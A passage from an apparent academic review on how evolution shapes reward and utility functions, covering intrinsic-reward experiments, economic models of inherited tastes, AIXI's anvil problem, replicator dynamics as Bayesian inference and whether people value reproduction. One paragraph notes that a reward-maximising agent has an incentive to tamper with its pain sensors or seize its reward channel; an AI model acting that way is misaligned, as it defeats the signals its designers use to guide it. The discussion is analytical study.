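The agent that valued only eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and in most lives it got stuck. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. Orseau proposed knowledge as an agent's only goal, but here a preference for novelty arises because it compensates for a fault in the agent's model.

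Singh and colleagues found these rewards by testing large numbers of candidates, and they chose which features a reward could refer to. Their results therefore show that thirst, play and curiosity can increase fitness, but not that natural selection would produce them. Selection seems likely to produce a simple trait like thirst, because even a slightly larger penalty for being thirsty helps a little, so mutations can improve the trait gradually.

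### Planning three steps ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, examined when a proxy is useful. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, then varied how many steps ahead it could plan and looked for the best reward at each depth. From the worst starting position, the agent needs to plan eight steps ahead.

At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. At depth 8 or more, a reward for eating only was optimal. At depths in between, a proxy that included novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unbounded agents never need a proxy, because if an agent can find the policy with the highest expected fitness, no other reward can lead it to a better one.

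The difference is easy to calculate for a life of ten steps. In each of steps 1 to 8, an animal can gather one unit of food or rest. In step 9, it can gather another unit of food or build a nest. In step 10, an animal with a nest has on average one offspring for every three units of food it has gathered, and an animal without a nest has none. The animal understands all of this, but when it plans three steps ahead, it counts only the rewards of the present step and the next two.

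Suppose its only reward is offspring. In steps 1 to 7 it sees no further than step 9, where there are no offspring yet, so gathering and resting look equally good. If it chooses at random, it gathers 3.5 units on average. In step 8 it can see the offspring in step 10, so it gathers one more unit and then builds a nest. On average, it ends with 4.5 units and 1.5 offspring.

If each unit of food also brings a reward of 1, the animal gathers food in each of the first eight steps. In step 9, another unit of food would bring 1 and a nest would bring $8/3$, or about 2.67, so the animal builds the nest.

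| Reward | Offspring when planning three steps ahead | Offspring when planning ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring only | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Food only | 0 | 0 |
| Food and offspring, 1 each | 2.67 | 2.67 |

An animal that planned ten steps ahead would gain nothing from valuing food. The three-step planner gains more than one offspring from valuing it, as long as the reward for food is not too large. If a unit of food brought a reward of 3, either animal would gather food in step 9 and die without a nest. The thirst penalty in the hungry-thirsty task needed a similar balance.

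A proxy can offset other limits besides short planning. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, an agent could not tell apart two positions in a dark room on its way to the worm. When eating was its only reward, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. A reward that penalised places where the model made errors and encouraged actions it had seldom tried led the agent to take the longer route. It then ate about six times as often, almost as much as was possible.

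An AIXI agent could benefit from a proxy for fitness even though it plans to the end of its life, because unlimited planning does not guarantee correct beliefs. Suppose its reward were its number of offspring, and a dogmatic prior made it expect to have none if it departed from a particular policy. It would then follow that policy. If its expectation were false, a strong enough taste for novelty would lead it to try other actions and might give it more descendants. Fitness is therefore the best reward for a planner only if the planner also has suitable beliefs about how its actions affect fitness.

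### Why not value offspring alone?

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what an individual can learn during one life. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) studies individuals that must choose between gambles with unknown odds. An individual whose utility for each outcome matches the expected number of offspring from it can adapt quickly to any odds with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is best for reproduction whatever the odds must make the same choices as such an individual.

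Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner cannot follow events from day to day, so she gives the manager an incentive and lets him decide. Similarly, an inherited utility function can reflect that a varied diet has been good for many generations of ancestors, while the individual learns where each food grows this year. The comparison is useful, although evolution has no goal of its own, unlike an owner seeking profits.

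The individual could in principle learn from its own offspring which foods are good, but it has too few of them. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. The chance that A wins is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49$ and the chance of a tie is also $\tfrac49$, so the individual chooses A with probability $\tfrac49+\tfrac29=\tfrac23$ and commits to the worse option with probability $\tfrac13$.

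An individual born with a taste for A never makes this mistake. Not counting offspring from the trials, it averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the experimenters. After ten generations, a lineage with the inherited taste would be about twice as large as a lineage of experimenters. These figures depend on A remaining the better option. If the better option changed often, the experimenters would have more offspring.

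Rayo and Robson (2012) use the same division of information in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* to explain why people care about food for its own sake. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* adds that fitness takes longer than a lifetime to measure, so organisms need signals that arrive soon enough to learn from. For example, a grandchild's success comes too late to inform a grandparent's choice of mate.

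These models assume that selection shapes a utility function that guides flexible choices. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary work that lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Selection can also produce reflexes and habits that serve no common utility, such as, perhaps, a moth's flight towards a lamp. The case for an inherited utility is stronger for animals that learn, because a learner needs some way to tell good results from bad ones.

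### Utility as a correction to beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, calculate how strong an inherited taste should be. An animal can eat some food that is risky to get, or leave it. Eating changes the animal's chance of surviving to reproduce by $\Delta$, which the animal estimates as $\delta$. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and eating itself adds a utility of $y$. The animal eats if $y+\delta>0$.

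If the animal understood its world perfectly, the best $y$ would be zero, and it would eat only in order to reproduce. In general the best $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0.$$

In words, the animal should be undecided at exactly the estimate for which eating, on average, really makes no difference.

For example, suppose the true difference averages $0.1+0.5\delta$. When the animal estimates that eating will lower its chances by 0.1, eating raises them by 0.05 on average. Without a taste for food, the animal would refuse to eat. The best taste is $y=0.2$, because eating makes no difference on average when the estimate is −0.2.

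The taste corrects the animal's errors in close decisions, which can differ from its average error. If its typical estimate is 0.6 and the true value is typically 0.4, it usually overrates food. It still needs a push towards eating, because a small change in $y$ affects only decisions where it is nearly undecided, and in those it underrates food. The push should be larger when the animal's estimates are less informative. If the true difference averages $0.1+0.1\delta$, the best $y$ is 1, and the animal eats almost regardless of its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to blink, which nobody can resist for long, and we are unlikely to have reliable information that blinking is a bad idea.

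Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust an animal's tastes more easily than it can correct its beliefs, since a mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, while inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require a very complicated brain. They assume that the animal uses a single rule to turn every kind of signal into a probability, and find that even the best such rule generally leaves errors that tastes can help correct.

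The utility function that best serves reproduction therefore depends on the agent's beliefs. If someone gave the animal accurate estimates but left its taste at 0.2, it would eat even when it correctly expected eating to lower its chances by 0.1. In a universal agent, tastes might likewise compensate for a poor prior but could be harmful with a better one.

Utilities that evolved this way may not be simple functions of what happens to the animal. Suppose an animal has good information about hunting but poor information about the next famine. It should trust its judgment about whether to hunt, but seldom its judgment that a meal in front of it isn't worth eating. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. The value of not eating then depends on whether the food is in sight, which is why people put cashews out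 of sight before dinner.

### Anvils and pain

The anvil problem is an objection to building AIXI into a physical machine. In AIXI's formula, the agent's computation is not part of the world, so a machine that approximated AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen.

Even an agent that considers the possibility of its own death cannot confirm it by experience. Suppose that 1,000 agents each give equal probability to the hypothesis that heavy blows are harmless and the hypothesis that each blow has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent. In fact the blows are dangerous, and after twenty blows each, about 122 agents survive. By Bayes' rule, each survivor now gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only 0.11, because survival was more likely if the blows were harmless. Only the agents that died received evidence against the harmless hypothesis, and they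 can no longer learn from it.

Natural selection can adapt a lineage to dangers that kill its members before they can learn from them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution is likely to make us especially afraid of dangers that we cannot safely investigate. Pain serves a similar function by attaching a negative reward to events that an animal survives but that resemble the ones that killed its relatives.

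Suppose an animal can reach food by jumping from a ledge or by walking round. A jump brings 1 meal and walking brings 0.5, but 1 jump in 20 kills the animal before it eats. It has 100 opportunities to feed and does not know that it can die. It expects 100 meals from jumping and 50 from walking, so it jumps, and on average it gets only about 19 before a fall kills it. If every landing also hurts, with a reward of −0.6, a jump is worth only 0.4, so the animal walks and gets its 50 meals, still without knowing that a jump could kill it.

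Wyeth thinks that evolution must have patched problems of this kind, for instance through pain, though apparently not very thoroughly. He points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that the mind is separate from the body. He also argues that a slightly extended AIXI could learn part of the lesson itself, if it can observe what its body does. Its limbs usually make the movements it has chosen, so if a knock makes an arm jerk the wrong way, the agent can learn that knocks interfere with its control over its body. It then has a reason to avoid them, because it earns less reward when it has less control.

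An agent could plausibly learn about damage from survivable injuries that resemble a fatal one, without first having a theory of its own death. It can miss dangers that cause no such injuries, such as carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill a sleeper without causing pain. The agent must also extrapolate from small knocks to anvils, and how it does this depends on its prior. Even then, it will protect its body only if a working body helps it get what it values.

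Another weakness of pain as a safeguard is that capable agents can remove it. Suppose the animal on the ledge finds a leaf that would numb its legs for life, but getting the leaf means giving up 5 meals. It now expects 95 units of reward from numbing its legs and jumping, and 50 from walking. The better it plans, the more likely it is to find such a leaf. A reward-maximiser with pain sensors has the same incentive to tamper with them as it has to seize its reward channel. In this example, knowing that falls can kill would stop the animal from jumping, but pain was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

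### Writing the evolutionary reward down

Natural selection can revise an inborn reward only from one generation to the next, but a designer who can measure success directly can revise an agent's reward during its life. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) do this by using the agent's experience to make small changes to its reward that serve the designer's goal better.

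Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without evolved rewards. They call a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it leads an agent to maximise its fitness. In nature, they argue, selection slowly improves this alignment but never completes it, because the fitness of a behaviour depends on what other agents do, and they are also learning and evolving. If most animals in a forest start to feed at night, a preference for daytime foraging may increase fitness more than it did before.

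Simulating both evolution and learning takes a lot of computation, because testing each change of reward requires whole lifetimes of learning. Abrantes and colleagues therefore use a fixed reward, based on survival and the reproduction of the agent's genes, and have agents learn to maximize it. The reward takes account of relatives in proportion to the genes they share, on average one half for human siblings and one eighth for first cousins. An agent thus cooperates with its family to different degrees, whereas most earlier work on cooperation divided agents into teams that shared either everything or nothing. In two simple simulated environments, Abrantes and colleagues report that their agents survived and reproduced their genes better than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

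They acknowledge that their reward works only in a simulation, because it comes from outside the agent, "given by God". The programmers can read every agent's genes and record every birth, but an animal has no sense organ that counts copies of its genes. They also say that the reward is always aligned with fitness but not guaranteed to be optimally aligned. As the experiments with thirst and worms illustrate, a short-lived learner can learn less from a reward that measures fitness exactly than from a reward for drinking or for going somewhere new.

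## Reproduction and prediction in growing lineages

One animal has too few offspring to learn much from them, but a large population produces thousands or millions of results in every generation. Types that suit their surroundings become more common, by the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating. In some lineages the growth rate is also a log score. Natural selection can therefore look like a predictor, which raises the hope that prediction can explain utility after all.

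### One equation for selection and belief

Consider a population of several types that reproduce without mutating. Type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population, and its fitness $f_i$ is the average number of offspring that each of its members leaves. Its share in the next generation is

$$x_i'=\frac{x_if_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=\sum_j x_jf_j.$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation. It has the same form as Bayes' rule,

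$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)},$$

as Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed independently.

| Selection | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|
| Share of type $i$ now | Prior probability of hypothesis $i$ |
| Fitness of type $i$ | Likelihood: the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave to the evidence |
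| Average fitness of the population | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share of type $i$ in the next generation | Posterior probability of hypothesis $i$ |

If type A makes up 20 per cent of a population and leaves three offspring for every one that type B leaves, its share rises to $0.6/1.4$, or 43 per cent. A person who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, also arrives at 43 per cent. Both calculations depend only on ratios, so fitness can take the place of likelihood even when fitness is greater than 1.

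In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, Campbell (2016) concludes that natural selection really is a process of inference. Shalizi makes the more careful claim that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) defends this direction of the comparison, because the equation describes any set of quantities that grow in proportion to their size. For example, savings accounts with different interest rates change their shares of the total in the same way, even though they aren't learning.

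### Where the match fails

Mutation breaks the equivalence because a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero under Bayesian updating, whatever the evidence. If 1 per cent of type A's offspring are of type B, however, B reappears in every generation, however badly it does. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that the equation with mutation matches the prediction step for a hidden state that can change over time. In methods of this kind, the influence of old evidence usually decays exponentially, whereas Solomonoff's predictor retains all past evidence. Akyıldız therefore thinks that evolution tracks its present surroundings more than it learns about the world.

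Fitness can also depend on how common each type is. If birds learn to look for whichever of two moth colours they meet most often, each colour does better when it is rare, and the population may settle at half of each. Bayes' rule has no counterpart to this, because the strength of the evidence for a hypothesis does not depend on how probable the hypothesis already was. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as the special case of the replicator equation in which fitness does not depend on how common each type is.

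The equation also assumes an infinite population. In a real one, a useful new type begins with a single individual, which may die young. The type can therefore be lost by chance, whereas a Bayesian never loses a good hypothesis this way. If members of the new type leave 1.1 offspring on average and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the type dies out about 82 per cent of the time.

Iacovacci instead proposes comparing evolution to a series of experiments. A parent and an offspring with one mutation share the rest of their genes and their surroundings, so the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's effect. Such pairs contain information that the record of survivors in Algorithmic Common Intelligence lacks. For example, if a mutant that never scratched its ear left as many offspring as its parent, we could infer that scratching made no difference. Iacovacci's results apply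 to asexual organisms in an unchanging environment. Even there, a useless mutation can spread if it arises in the same lineage as a useful one.

### Wet years and dry years

A lineage of annual plants lives where each year is wet with probability 0.7 and dry with probability 0.3. A fraction $q$ of its seeds always develop for wet conditions and the rest for dry ones. Plants that match the year leave two offspring each, and the others die without any. The lineage therefore multiplies by $2q$ in a wet year and by $2(1-q)$ in a dry year, and its long-run growth rate in bits per generation is

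$$g(q)=0.7\log_2(2q)+0.3\log_2\big(2(1-q)\big).$$

A growth rate of one bit means that the lineage doubles in every generation.

| Seeds prepared for wet years | Expected offspring per plant | Growth rate, bits per generation | Size after 70 wet and 30 dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 70% | 1.16 | 0.119 | About 3,700 times larger |
| 90% | 1.32 | −0.103 | About 1,260 times smaller |
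| 100% | 1.40 | −∞ | Extinct |

The best strategy differs between the two measures of fitness. Preparing every seed for wet years gives the most expected offspring, but the first dry year kills the whole lineage. After ten years, the lineage's expected size is 29 plants for each one it began with. This average comes entirely from the 2.8 per cent of cases in which all ten years are wet and the lineage grows 1,024-fold.

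If we treat $q$ as the probability that the lineage assigns to a wet year, its growth rate is one bit plus its average log score, because $\log_2(2q)=1+\log_2 q$. The average log score is highest when $q$ equals the true probability, so the lineage that prepares 70 per cent of its seeds for wet years eventually outgrows every other lineage with a fixed $q$. One that prepares 90 per cent falls behind it by 0.22 bits per generation, the difference between their average log scores.

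John Kelly found the same rule for gamblers in 1956. A gambler who bets all his money on every horse race does best in the long run if the share he puts on each horse equals its chance of winning. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) applies this reasoning to organisms. It grew out of a 2005 preprint by Bergstrom and Lachmann, which shows that the best split does not depend on the size of the payoffs. If plants that matched a wet year left four offspring instead of two, the lineage should still prepare 70 per cent of its seeds for wet years.

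This result holds only if mismatched plants die. If they each left one offspring instead, the lineage would grow fastest by preparing every seed for wet years (0.70 bits, compared with 0.65 for the 70 per cent split), and the best split would no longer be a good forecast.

The fitness of some types doesn't correspond to any forecast. For example, a succulent that stores water might leave 1.5 offspring in any year. Dividing its fitness by two, as we did to turn the other plants' fitness into probabilities, gives 0.75 for a wet year and 0.75 for a dry one. These numbers add up to 1.5, so they can't be probabilities. Yet the succulent grows by 0.58 bits per generation and soon outnumbers the lineage with the perfect forecast.

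### When log growth is the right measure

Logarithms matter here because every plant in the lineage meets the same weather, and the growth factors of good and bad years multiply together. Bergstrom and Lachmann call this aggregate risk, with drought as their example, and contrast it with idiosyncratic risk, such as predation, which strikes members of a herd separately. Suppose instead that each seed lands in its own patch of ground, which is wet with probability 0.7 independently of the others. A large lineage then multiplies by almost exactly the expected number of offspring per plant in every generation. It does best by preparing every seed for wet ground, because some seeds always land there.

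Expected offspring is also the natural measure of what a plant will leave behind after one generation. Over many generations of shared risk, the lineage with the highest growth rate will dominate. Both measures may be inadequate if food becomes scarce as the lineages grow, or if the lineages interfere with each other.

The same distinction affects the value of information. If the plants could foresee every year's weather, the lineage would double every year, and its growth rate would rise from 0.119 bits to 1. The gain of 0.88 bits is the mutual information between the forecast and the weather, which is the average amount by which the forecast reduces uncertainty about the weather. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove that this holds for imperfect signals too, provided that mismatched plants die. If early rain comes in 90 per cent of wet years and 10 per cent of dry ones, and all the plants notice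 it, the gain is 0.46 bits.

But the gain can exceed the mutual information if each plant has its own signal. If the signals are independently right 90 per cent of the time, nine-tenths of a large lineage match the weather every year. The lineage then multiplies by 1.8 in every generation, a gain of 0.73 bits over plants without a signal. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) proves that the average gain from such signals always exceeds their mutual information, because selection favours the individuals that happened to receive better signals.

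These calculations don't require a plant to want its lineage to grow. A seed that develops for dry conditions leaves 0.6 offspring on average, while one that develops for wet conditions leaves 1.4, yet under the lineage's best policy 30 per cent of seeds develop for dry conditions. The forecast lies in the mix of seeds across the whole lineage, not in any single seed.

The payoffs also determine which forecast succeeds. If mismatched plants doubled and matched ones died, the lineage that prepared 30 per cent of its seeds for wet years would win, even though wet years would be as likely as before. In the original example, accurate prediction leads to reproduction only because plants that match the weather reproduce. Reward has the same role in AIXI as these payoffs have here, but the payoffs follow from how plants use water.

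### A population as a mixture

The bound that protects a universal predictor applies to competing lineages as well. Let lineage $i$ begin with a share $w_i$ of the population and multiply by a total factor $G_i$ over many generations. If the lineages do not affect each other, the whole population multiplies by

$$G=\sum_i w_iG_i\ge w_iG_i,$$

and therefore

$$\log_2G\ge\log_2G_i-\log_2\frac1{w_i}.$$

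The population's total growth falls behind that of its best lineage by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits, however long they compete.

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of the plants that prepare 50, 70 and 90 per cent of their seeds for wet years. After 70 wet years and 30 dry ones, the 70 per cent lineage makes up 99.97 per cent of the population. The population has grown by 10.3 bits, and it would have grown by 11.9 if it had consisted of that lineage from the start. The difference of 1.6 bits is $\log_2 3$, because the lineage began as one third of the population. If it had begun as one in a million, the difference would be at most 20 bits, or about 170 generations of growth at 0.119 bits each.

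For a single agent, this bound limits only prediction errors, and a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent following a terrible policy. For a population, the bound also covers actions, because each lineage follows its own rule and the results of all the rules count. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell case, a single agent has to choose and may lose everything, while a population that sends half of its members each way loses one bit because half of them go to hell.

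A universal population would contain every computable rule for preparing seeds, with larger shares for rules with shorter programs. No such population could exist, because a rule with a 1,000-bit program would need a share of about $2^{-1000}$, and Earth has only about $10^{30}$, or $2^{100}$, bacteria. Mutation can introduce missing rules later, but the bound then applies only from the generation in which a rule appears. There is also no general reason why the rules that mutation produces most often should have the shortest programs on the reference machine.

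### From rewards to thermodynamics

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, dispute the idea that the regress of utilities can end with selection because selection has no utility. The dogmas in the title are three assumptions of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. The field concentrates on environments at the expense of a theory of agents, views learning as the search for a final solution, and treats every goal as the maximisation of a single reward.

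Hamidi and Deacon trace where rewards come from. An engineer can give a machine its reward, but then the goals are the engineer's. Homeostatic theories of motivation do better by deriving an animal's reward from its body's needs. On this view, drinking is rewarding because it brings the body's water content closer to a setpoint, the level the body tends to maintain. The setpoints come from evolution. But evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon look for something earlier that could produce such things.

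They find it in Deacon's theory of autogenesis, which combines two chemical processes, neither of which would last long alone. In the first, several catalysts speed up each other's production until they use up their ingredients or drift apart. In the second, molecules assemble themselves into a shell until none are left. Suppose that the first process also makes the molecules for the shell. Shells then form fastest around the catalysts and enclose them, which stops them from drifting away or using up all the ingredients nearby. If a shell breaks, the reactions start again and build one or more new shells. This arrangement can outlast all the molecules in it. In Deacon's account, heredity comes later, when molecules such as RNA take over part of the job of preserving the arrangement.

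Hamidi and Deacon consider such a system a minimal agent, with standards of its own because it can succeed or fail at persisting. They acknowledge that this is far from a theory of human agency and that they have not shown how a similar process could start Darwinian selection inside a brain.

The proposal addresses a real gap in research on the origin of life, though it is less clear that it is needed to end the regress of utilities. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the regress cannot stop at evolution, partly because evolution has no purposes and so cannot be an agent. But a causal explanation of utility can stop there for exactly that reason. What made selection possible is a good question about chemistry, but the explanation of thirst would hold even if that question went unanswered.

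Their claim about standards is harder to accept. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of an isolated system tends to increase. This holds whether a broken shell repairs itself or its contents disperse, and the law does not make either outcome a success. If we call repair a success because the system persists, we have chosen persistence as our standard, much as Pyinya chose to label surviving histories "right".

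Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single reward can represent an animal's goals. Consider an animal that wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5 per cent. Foraging brings ten units of food and a 10 per cent risk, and staying in its burrow brings neither. Its best plan is to toss a coin to decide whether to forage. If the reward is for food, minus a penalty for risk, the coin toss can never be better than both of the other plans, because its value is always the average of theirs. This argument is mathematically correct, but it is doubtful that animals have such goals. A body has lethal limits for temperature or water, but these are not limits on the probability of death. An animal that refused any amount of food at a 5.1 per cent risk would probably leave fewer descendants than one that accepted more risk for enough food.

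### Replicators among random programs

Hamidi and Deacon describe the appearance of a ready-made self-copying molecule as close to a miracle. Self-copying can begin by chance, at least in a computer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a virtual "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Each string is a program in a simple language with ten instructions, which move pointers, change or copy bytes, and form loops. In every round, the computer joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and separates the halves. Since programs and data share the same bytes, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. No fitness function rewards any program.

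Little happens at first, but in some runs a string that copies itself onto its partners appears and soon fills the soup with copies. This happened within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. To find out whether the replicators had been present from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and only three had been taken over. When they planted a working replicator at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

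Newer work by some of the same researchers weakens part of that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to test to find the first one.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
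| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful byte value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction is more effective than blind sampling at finding replicators, but much less effective than sampling from a well-chosen mixture of bytes. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although a replicator needs it to spread. Chance and copying are therefore enough to start a competition in this soup, without any utility function.

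However, the soup did not have to produce everything that life needs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the soup's interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions, is fixed. This supports Hamidi and Deacon's point that a molecule carries no usable information until something can read it. The choice of language also affects whether replicators appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which their shortest handmade replicator needed 60 bytes. Replicators spread when the researchers planted one, but none appeared by itself in billions of executions, even in a variant of the language in which 25 bytes were enough.

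The experiment shows how selection can begin without a goal, but it does not explain how an agent gets a utility function. A self-copying string does not predict anything or compare possible futures. Selection would still have to produce a nervous system, or something like one, before there were any preferences.

### Living longer without a reward

In an earlier experiment, *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) started with small neural networks that sensed and acted in video games and simulated robots. The networks received no reward. They occupied cells in a row, and at every step of its life each network had some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. Networks that lived longer therefore tended to leave more copies.

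In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a cart and died if the pole fell. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th network, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its copies filled the row.

The results in the video games were less conventional. Winning ended a network's life, so the successful networks kept the game going instead. In Pong, where a network died if it missed the ball, they found a position from which the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, where the game stops when the last alien dies, they destroyed all the aliens except one and then dodged its shots.

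Schmidgall and Hays then changed the rules of Pong so that a network also starved unless it scored regularly. The new networks found a position from which they scored points and never lost any. Changing the conditions for survival changed the goal the networks appeared to pursue, much as a new reward would have.

The phrase "without reward" is accurate, because no network received a reward and nobody ranked the networks by score. But it can mislead, because Schmidgall and Hays decided what counted as death, what provided energy and how copying worked, and they chose some of these rules to get behaviour that interested them. The experiment also gives no evidence that the networks valued staying alive. Mutation set their connections at birth, and a fixed set of reactions that kept the ball in play would have left just as many copies as a desire to survive.

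## Whether evolved agents value reproduction

Unlike a network that plays Pong, people can say whether they want to reproduce. Hardly anyone wants as many children as possible, although all of their ancestors reproduced. Three claims about evolved agents therefore need separate names. The causal claim is that natural selection explains why an agent has its utility function. The content claim is that this utility function assigns value to reproduction itself. The normative claim is that the agent has a reason to reproduce.

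Natural selection can shape an animal's utility function without making the animal value reproduction, because selection acts only on the behaviour that the function produces in the conditions the animal actually meets. Imagine that some of our ancestors wanted as many descendants as possible, while others wanted sex and became attached to any children who resulted. Without contraception, both kinds might have left four children on average, and selection would have favoured neither. Once contraception is available, those who want descendants ignore it and still have four children, while those who want sex may have one. Knowing that selection produced us therefore does not tell us which kind we are, but the desire for sex is the more likely result because proxy rewards have advantages for animals with limited foresight.

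The causal claim doesn't imply the normative claim either, because a complete explanation of how someone came to want something may not establish whether it is worth wanting.

### Dawkins on wasps and DNA

In *God's utility function*, Richard Dawkins (1995) borrows the economists' term "utility function" for whatever a system seems designed to maximise. He argues that living things seem designed to maximise the survival of DNA rather than happiness, and that the survival of DNA does not ensure happiness. For example, a female digger wasp lays her egg in a caterpillar that she has paralysed but not killed, so that her larva will have fresh meat. Darwin wrote that he could not believe a kind God had deliberately created the ichneumon wasps, which have similar habits.

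"The survival of DNA" summarises which traits became common and why. No agent has it as a utility function, despite Dawkins's title, "God's Utility Function". The wasp knows nothing about DNA, and Dawkins does not believe in a God who cares about it. The summary therefore supports the causal claim but does not settle what the wasp wants, if it wants anything.

### Diet and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that evolved because it raised fitness, and an organism keeps carrying out its adaptations even when they no longer raise fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them led people to the calories they needed. People in rich countries still have that taste, although extra calories now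 harm them and a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find.

The LessWrong page *adaptation executors* argues that our sense of taste does not aim at fitness. If it did, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen.

One could object that a chess computer also merely executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's way to tell the cases apart. A goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and keeps to it despite disturbances. When an opponent does something unexpected, the chess computer finds new moves that still tend to win. Hunger passes the test with respect to food. In an example from *Willpower,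 Human and Machine*, people inherit hunger and work out for themselves that they can satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. But hunger does not pass the test with respect to fitness, because human taste did not change in a way that kept fitness high when food became plentiful.

Contraception provides a similar test for reproduction, because people deliberately use it to have sex without pregnancy. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.7 children per woman in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size, so at that rate each generation would be about a third as large as the one before. Parents might raise their fitness by having fewer children and investing more in each, but a couple that has one child instead of three will have as many grandchildren only if that child has three times as many children as each of the three would have had. This is implausible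 where almost everybody has small families.

Many people want children, and some go through years of medical treatment to have them. The content claim is therefore partly true of them, though they usually want a child to bring up. Adoptive parents get this without passing on any genes. A man who donated sperm as often as clinics allowed could leave dozens of descendants, yet few men seem eager to do so. Many people value reproduction among other things, but it does not appear to be the source of their other values.

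### Functions and goals

Okasha's article gives an example of an animal whose goal can be distinguished from what selection favoured. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down every day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal of the behaviour. The behaviour's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. In nature, the right light level usually goes with safety, but a lamp can separate the two, as contraception separates sex from having children.

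The separation between function and goal is less clear when the function lies further along the same causal chain. If eating keeps an animal alive and staying alive lets it reproduce, eating also raises fitness, and Okasha notes that choosing one of these effects as *the* function is partly a matter of convention. A biologist could say that the function of hunger is to make the animal eat, so that function and goal coincide. But this only brings the function closer to the goal the animal already has, and does not give the animal a desire for offspring.

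Biologists also attribute goals to animals as a convenient way of reasoning. They might say that female rats kill their malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Treating the rat as a rational agent that maximises fitness can help a biologist work out why the behaviour evolved, but the explanation is not evidence that the rat has thought about survival rates.

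### Whose fitness?

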